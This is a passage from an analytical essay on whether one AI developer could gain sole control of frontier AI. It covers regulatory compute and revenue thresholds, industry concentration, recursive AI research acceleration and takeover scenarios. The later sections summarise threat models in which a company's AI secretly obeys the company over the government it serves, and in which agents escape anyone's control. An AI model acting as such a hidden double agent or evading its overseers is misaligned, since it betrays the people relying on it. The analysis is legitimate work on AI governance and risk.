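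On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not give the definition. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment to the contract. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively.

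The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it had been dropped. This is probably right, but the announcement did not mention research methods either, so the panel may still have a role.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling them. ABC News' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who thought the deal would help OpenAI sell its shares to the public. That makes sense, because it would be awkward to tell investors in a prospectus that OpenAI owes Microsoft a fifth of its revenue until an unnamed panel decides otherwise.

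The episode is decent evidence that AGI makes a bad trigger for a contract. Two companies with good lawyers, plenty of technical knowledge and billions of dollars at stake tried relying on a board, a profit target and a panel, and ended up with a date and a sum of money. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause to a judge's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it". One difficulty it describes is measuring a system's ability to do work if legal or ethical worries are slowing its use.

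But OpenAI never publicly declared AGI under the clause, so no panel had to rule and no court had to interpret the definition. The companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to simplify their deal. A date could replace AGI only because the contract was about dividing money. Lawmakers who want to restrain the holder of a dangerously capable system can't substitute a date, so they need something else to measure.

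### Counting the operations used in training

The most popular substitute is training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For most language models, the total is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

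A developer has to plan this number in advance, because it determines how many chips the training run will need and for how long. A regulator can therefore ask about a model before it exists, which is a big advantage over testing.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model above a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as its test results or number of users.

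California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. Llama 3.1 was above the European threshold but well below California's. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish information about the model when releasing it. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

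The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

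These laws mainly concern disclosure and precautions, and none of them prevents a developer from training the largest model in the world and keeping it to itself.

### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, so the same capability takes less compute each year. If a capability needs C FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, it will need C / g^t FLOP after t years.

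If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP now and efficiency improves threefold a year, it will need about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will need about 4.6 × 10^23. The compute required would fall below Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months at the threefold rate and about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. Their range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Sixfold a year is slightly faster than that range, but it is not absurd for a period in which AI systems do part of the research.

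Lowering the threshold enough to catch the capability in the sixfold case would come close to covering systems like GPT-3, along with many university projects and small companies. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, could barely do arithmetic. Even a fixed threshold covers more and more developers, because the leading developers use more compute every year.

A single compute threshold can't address for long both the risk that anybody at all might build a dangerous model and the risk that one developer will get far ahead of the others. To address the first risk, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. For the second, it makes more sense to raise the threshold as the frontier advances, because the leader will probably be using far more than 10^26 FLOP.

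Both jurisdictions anticipated part of this problem. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

### Abilities that the training total misses

Even an up-to-date training-compute threshold would miss some of what makes a model capable, partly because a model can also use a lot of compute when it answers a question. For example, it can write out a long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and choose the best. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on an early version of its puzzles. The model scored 75.7% in one setting and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute, although its training FLOP were the same in both cases.

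This matters for sole control because a company with an enormous number of chips can run its internal model at settings no customer could afford, even though the model's total training compute is the same as for the version on sale. Any law covering this would have to count a company's daily chip use, not just its use during training runs.

Another gap comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's outputs. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train the same 32-billion-parameter model. When trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, the model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. When trained instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, it solved 72.6%. Distillation is also generally far cheaper than training by trial and error.

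The AI Act's preamble partly addresses this by counting synthetic data generation as training compute. That would cover the compute used to run the teacher to produce examples, but the preamble does not mention the compute used to train the teacher, which is usually far larger. New York's legislators went further in the June 2025 version of their bill, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. A regulator enforcing such a rule would have to find out where a model's training text came from.

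A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher, so distillation is mostly a way to catch up, and a law that doesn't cover distilled models will mostly miss developers who are behind. That is tolerable in a rule about who is ahead, though it would be a bad failure in a law against bioweapons.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI bill in 2024, he objected that a rule aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold as the vetoed bill, 10^26 FLOP of training compute. His decision was understandable, because nobody had offered a replacement that a regulator could check as easily.

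### Revenue and spending

Revenue is even easier to check, since companies already keep audited accounts. The revenue threshold in California's law exists mainly to spare small firms the paperwork. It counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so Google could not get under it by putting its AI researchers in a separate subsidiary with no sales.

Revenue works badly as a measure when one developer quietly gets ahead. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence and announced that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. A company with this plan could have billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP in California, it would have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to give the state a safety framework or a summary of the risks from internal use. A developer that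 kept all its work to itself would therefore have the fewest obligations under the law. Revenue is also a delayed measure, because the law uses the figure from the previous calendar year.

Spending would be a better measure. In 2025, Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should regulate companies rather than individual models, and suggested spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. A spending trigger would cover a company with no customers, and one whose abilities were spread over many models, each below the compute threshold. Companies would surely dispute which expenses count as AI research, but they already have similar disputes with tax authorities.

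### The thresholds that companies set for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies of measuring dangerous abilities directly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" level, at which OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model, and a "Critical" level, at which it must have them even during development.

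The self-improvement threshold is the most relevant to sole control, because a developer whose AI does its research could get far ahead of everyone else. A model reaches Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (about four weeks) and keeps this up for several months. If a developer waited four months to confirm the speed-up, it would gain about four generations in the meantime, so the second test would trigger the threshold only after the developer had a huge lead.

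The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar threshold, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models (compute adjusted for better methods) had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, so the policy set the threshold at a thousandfold increase in a single year. This threshold is numerical, but outsiders could not calculate the increase without knowing how much Anthropic's secret methods had improved. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

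The obvious objection is that the companies assess their own models. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision under the oversight of a board committee. All three have reasons to want the next model released on time. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable, but the rule could therefore weaken in the kind of race that people worry about.

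However, the companies have sometimes acted on these thresholds. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Anthropic had not established that its Claude Opus 4 model had crossed the threshold for helping to make weapons, but in May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

A "cannot rule out" standard is useful to lawmakers because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. Precautions apply unless tests show that a model lacks a given capability, so they still apply if the tests are too easy or the results are ambiguous. The standard will probably produce more false alarms as models improve, since almost any strong model will be hard to clear, but this gives developers who want to avoid false alarms a reason to pay for better tests.

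California's law makes these policies partly enforceable. A large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions. The developer also writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

| What a rule could measure | How easy it is to check | When it takes effect | How close it is to the danger of sole control |
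|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly easy with access to chip and training records | Before training begins | Loose, and looser every year that the number stays fixed |
| Revenue or profit | Easy from audited accounts | A year or more late | Poor, because it misses AI that a company keeps for itself |
| Spending on AI research | Fairly easy, with disputes over what counts | Up to a year late | Moderate, because it shows who could be ahead |
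| A company's own capability thresholds | Hard without access to the model | Soon after testing, but months late for research speed | Close, but it ignores what rivals have |
| AGI declared by its owner and verified by a panel | Hard, and impossible if the owner keeps quiet | Whenever the owner chooses | Close in principle, but it ignores what rivals have |

The sensible approach is to use a simple measure to decide which developers to examine, and one that takes more work to decide what they must do. European and Californian law already do roughly this, using compute to decide which developers the rules cover and then requiring those developers to assess what their models can do. If high spending could also bring a developer under the rules, they would cover companies that train many smaller models or sell nothing.

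But no measure in the table shows how far ahead the leading developer is. The laws would treat a developer the same way whether it crossed every threshold on the same day as a rival or two years before anyone else. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to give the same tests to several companies' best unreleased models at about the same time, and these laws don't require any regulator to do that.

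## How concentrated is frontier AI today?

### Who has the best models

Outsiders can at least compare the models that companies have released. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Different models have been run on different benchmarks, so the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, which puts all the models on one scale. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

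GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by mid-2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. These figures are for individual models, so a company replacing its own leading model counts as a change. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies, apparently over a slightly longer period, so at least five of the 17 were probably companies replacing their own models.

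Among released models, the leads were small and no one was close to sole control. In the table that Epoch AI published in late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. OpenAI's best score had risen by about nine points in the previous eight and a half months, so the gap between first and fourth equals roughly four months of progress. The real differences may be smaller, because the uncertainty ranges of all four scores overlap.

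Unreleased models could change this picture, and Epoch AI warns that the leading companies do not always release their most capable ones. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before Mythos. If Mythos caused most of that increase, as seems likely, a model that few customers could use was already having large effects. Two companies that release similar products within weeks of each other could have a much longer gap between their unreleased models.

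### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months on average between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The test is generous because an open-weight model can pass with a lower score than the leading model's. When the researchers required a higher score, the average lag grew to six months. They also found an average score gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The true lag is probably longer than four months.

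Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, whose developers seem to tune them harder for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares results on public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two, though its data are admittedly imperfect. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, and the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

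Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. In an Epoch AI comparison covering models up to about December 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag largely reflect the same companies.

By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that American and Chinese models now alternate at the top of performance rankings, with differences close to the margin of error, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. The ECI seems the better guide to difficult work because it draws on many tests instead of a few rankings. But if Chinese developers do tune their models for public tests, even the ECI would overstate how close those models are to the frontier.

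A lag of this kind also differs from a lead, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The lag is the time since the leader first had what the follower has now, and it equals the lead only if both developers keep moving at the same speed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows how misleading the lag can be, using a different index in a snapshot from June 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had first reached only 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open-weight model would take to get there.

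### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Compute is much more concentrated than capability. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match a chip's operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100s, a quarter of the world's total.

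Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any of the top American owners. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any foreign compute that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the smuggled chips at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and the median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers also used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up, regardless of who owned them. About 72% of the compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

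But the big owners rent out much of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025 to do research and to train and run their models.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave |
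| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million | xAI |

Together, the five used about six million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were in operation worldwide, so their share was well under half, and OpenAI, the largest, used about a ninth. Much of the rest is probably used to recommend videos, choose advertisements, and run smaller companies' models.

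The table also shows that some developers depend on rivals for hardware. Google supplies a large share of the chips Anthropic uses to build models that compete with Google's. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre. As long as owners are willing to rent, a developer can be at the frontier without owning much hardware. If the owners stopped renting, OpenAI and Anthropic would quickly be in trouble.

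These figures are estimates from public filings, analysts' reports and satellite pictures, and they go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which helps Google produce its chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about half the computing power of all the Google-designed chips Google owned at the end of 2025. Even at known sites, who uses the chips is sometimes a guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with about 199,000 H100-equivalents, all owned by Google, but marks Google DeepMind's use of them as "speculative".

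### The companies that make the chips

The supply chain behind the chips is even narrower. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the others sold outside China. Almost all of these companies rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, for their processors. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them.

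A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all of it. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. By May 2026, memory accounted for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

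Newcomers can't enter these businesses quickly, because new factories take years to build. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can expand AI computing. China has its own chip designer, but Epoch AI expects that company, Huawei, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028.

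ASML and TSMC have more market power than any AI developer, but they don't train frontier models, and they sell to every large developer's suppliers. Their position matters for sole control mainly because a government that could direct their sales would have some influence over who can build AGI.

### Who gets the money

By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic accounted for about $65 billion and OpenAI for about $40 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic* (2026) by the investment firm Evli. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than its sales over the past twelve months.

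China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is uncertain, because neither company's books are public and Epoch AI builds its estimates partly from media reports, but the broad comparison doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Google and Meta are harder to compare because much of what they earn from AI comes through advertising and cloud computing, so any precise share of "the AI market" is rather arbitrary.

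Revenue is also a poor measure of how much people use each model. On OpenRouter, a service programmers use to send requests to many companies' models, Chinese models' share rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, Evli reports, again citing Bloomberg. Their makers still earned little by comparison. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch to whatever is cheap, so this is weak evidence about large companies or ordinary chatbot users.

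### Why many companies can have similar models

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, is the maker of GLM-5.3. It would be years behind if capability depended only on spending.

Followers are only months behind the leader because the knowledge of how to build a model spreads more easily than chips do. Developers publish papers and weights, researchers change jobs, and a follower can train on a stronger model's outputs. The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling, so a follower spends less than the leader did to reach it. Chips and the factories that make them can't be copied so easily. This is how the industry can have one maker of a vital machine, five big owners of chips and perhaps ten companies with good models.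 But these advantages help a follower catch up much more than they help it get ahead, and every model that has led the index has come from a developer with a great deal of compute.

The economist Jason Furman has described the leading edge of AI as "fiercely competitive". Noah Smith, an economics writer, used to think that AI might become a low-margin business like airlines, but by April 2026 he was less sure. In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling ahead and that Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. His main reason was cybersecurity, where defenders need a model at least as good as the attackers' model, so neither side can save money by using a weaker one. He expected the same arms race in financial trading, lawsuits and fraud prevention, which would let the two leaders charge high prices for years.

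Later evidence supports parts of both views. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) had judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Attackers therefore don't need a leading developer's permission to get a dangerous model. But the threat of such attacks also gives defenders a reason to pay for a better model, as Smith predicted.

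Compute is becoming more concentrated, as Smith feared. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. This assumes they can keep finding the money and chips, which is doubtful because both would eventually have to come from the rest of the economy.

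Even then there would be two giants, each with a model comparable to the other's best, so neither would have sole control unless the other fell well behind.

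## Could a short lead become sole control?

Leads among frontier developers now last weeks or a few months, which has been too short for anyone to gain much from them. A lead of that length could matter far more if AI took over the work of improving AI, because the leading developer would then have the best researchers as well as the best product.

### How AI research could feed on itself

So far, people have done most of the research that gets more capability out of the same chips. They come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. AI R&D automation means handing that work to AI. If AI does it well, each better method produces a better AI researcher, which can find the next method sooner.

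This loop doesn't necessarily speed up, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if each gain in research output more than offsets the extra difficulty of the next improvement.

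Tom Davidson, a co-author of the paper on AI-enabled coups, and Thomas Houlden modelled this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Much depends on a number called r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and doubling efficiency also doubles the research done each month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next three go like this:

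| Value of r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.8 months | 2 months | 1.4 months |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many doublings fit into about 14 months. Real algorithms would reach a limit first, and Davidson and Houlden include one in their model.

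Nobody knows which row is right. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year while research inputs also roughly tripled, which makes r about 1, on the boundary. But they cite estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs tripled in both cases, r could be anything from 0.4 to 2.1.

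Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into that time. Many of the inputs to their model are guesses, so these estimates are informed opinions partly based on mathematics.

The main objection to fast scenarios is that AI researchers, however quickly they wrote code, would still need chips to run experiments and see whether their ideas worked. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If experiments are indispensable, a million extra AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to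 measure how far extra labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) take seriously both this problem and the months it takes to train a model from scratch, but think there are possible workarounds. An obvious one is to test ideas on small models. This may not work very well, because there is evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. Small experiments could then miss the best ideas, and a developer would eventually need more chips to benefit from better algorithms.

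AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If training has two stages that cost the same and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress is very fast until the parts AI hasn't improved become the bottleneck. Such a spurt wouldn't last, but it could still put the leading developer far ahead for a few months.

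### What a three-month lead could be worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, recently asked an audience of about a hundred people how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research. About 40% of them worked at frontier AI companies. The typical answer was three months, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). When he asked how much of that lead the company would give up to develop its AI more safely, the typical answer was a third. The poll was an informal show of hands, but three months is in line with the gaps between companies' released models.

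A three-month lead is currently small. Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by about 15 points a year, or 3.75 points every three months, which is slightly less than the gap between the first- and fourth-ranked developers in May 2026.

Suppose instead that both developers progress ten times faster once they have automated their research, and that the second still reaches each level three months after the first. The leader would then be 37.5 points ahead on the index. That is nearly as much as the industry gained in the three and a half years between GPT-4, which scores about 126, and GPT-6 Astra, which scores 167.

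This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and tenfold is fast: Davidson and Houlden gave only about a one-in-five chance of progress that fast lasting a whole year. If progress were three times as fast as today, the gap would be about 11 points, or nine months of progress at today's speed. It's also hard to say what a point would mean for models so far beyond those the index was designed for.

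The example depends on the lead staying at three months. A developer speeds up when its AI becomes good enough at research, and the leader reaches that point first. The leader then has three months at the new speed while the second developer covers the last 3.75 points at the old one. If both sped up on the same day, 3.75 points apart, the second would cover that distance in about nine days.

The second developer then follows the same steep path and reaches the leader's current level three months later. If progress levels off in the meantime, the leader's advantage does too. The leader would have sole control, but might keep it for only a few months. To keep it longer, the leader would have to use those months to hold back its rivals or to gain power that did not depend on staying ahead. 80,000 Hours expects extreme concentration of power to reinforce itself in this way, since people who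 already have power could use their AI to secure it.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

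Even a jump from 1% to 26% in six months is consistent with the lack of a big acceleration. If AI made a quarter of a project instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only a third faster. The remaining work may also include the hardest decisions.

In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

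To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues looked back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and staff time is only part of what goes into research. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

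This is reasonable evidence that an explosion is not already under way, but weak evidence about next year. An average over 16 points can hide a steep rise at the end. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers, and Claude did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The 15% threshold also leaves out revenue. Better AI brings in money that pays for more chips, so a single company can speed up even if its research loop is too weak to keep accelerating on its own.

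In a study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times faster by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%.

In 2014, Paul Christiano argued that a small group with a head start would still do research more slowly than the rest of the world. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and talks about billions of AI agents that could soon outperform the best people at almost everything. A single company with that workforce might no longer be outnumbered by the rest of the world. His main worry, however, is that nobody, including the company that built them, will control these agents.

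The latest evidence may be less reassuring than Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* summarises a discussion of why revenue growth was slowing if, as METR had found, AI progress had doubled. Faster progress doesn't by itself prove that AI researchers caused it, since companies were also buying far more chips.

### From better AI to power over others

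In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how a company with vastly better AI might get past a government's army, courts and police. She begins with defence. AI can now find so many software flaws that developers need AI to find and fix them in time. She thinks people may come to need AI to defend against fraud, propaganda and drones too.

This is tolerable while several companies have similar models. But if one company is a few months ahead when its AI matches human AI researchers, Cotra thinks there is a good chance it will soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Human institutions and the other companies' AI might then be unable to defend against it, and people would have to rely on the leading company's own AI, Claude in her example, for protection.

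The company could sell this AI to the government, whose army and police would then depend on a single supplier. If the AI secretly put the company's orders first, the state would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep the AI to itself and use it as an enormous workforce to develop weapons that might threaten even the US military.

A company that sought control by selling AI to the army would need time, and officials could test the AI or insist on a second supplier. Developing weapons in secret might be quicker, but somebody would still have to obtain materials, build machines and test them, while the company's data centres sit at fixed addresses and use enormous amounts of electricity. Hacking is more worrying because it needs no factory and is already one of the things AI does best.

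Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about AI that escapes human control, but part of his argument also applies to a company planning to use its products against the state. Such a company would need governments and militaries to depend fully on AI, and Steckler disputes Cotra's prediction that they may come to do so.

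Cunningham and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A company could then be years ahead in software while its AI was no better than its rivals' at running a factory or predicting how a general will react.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how one group could gain sole control without anyone plotting to take it. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide what principles to train it on, and who may interpret or change them. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then control the AGI and the systems built after it. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board could become a world government in practice. This argument assumes that the developer can make AI reliably follow its wishes, and that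 the jump in ability is very large.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates how likely the different routes are. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that its builders solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. For someone who thinks there is an even chance that both assumptions hold, this amounts to a risk of about 12%.

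These figures are one author's judgements, and the ranges are wide. They come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose mistakes in reasoning, but the result is still a guess.

Most of the estimated risk involves heads of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The author considers these routes less likely because a government would probably notice if one of its companies was gaining too much power, and could step in.

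The company in Cotra's scenario succeeds if it moves faster than its government can understand and respond. So the two disagree mainly about speed and visibility, and a faster research loop would strengthen Cotra's case. A short lead could still matter if a company partnered with the head of government. The company would supply AI that nobody else had, and the head of government would supply soldiers, legal authority and a reason for officials to obey.

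### What could cut a lead short

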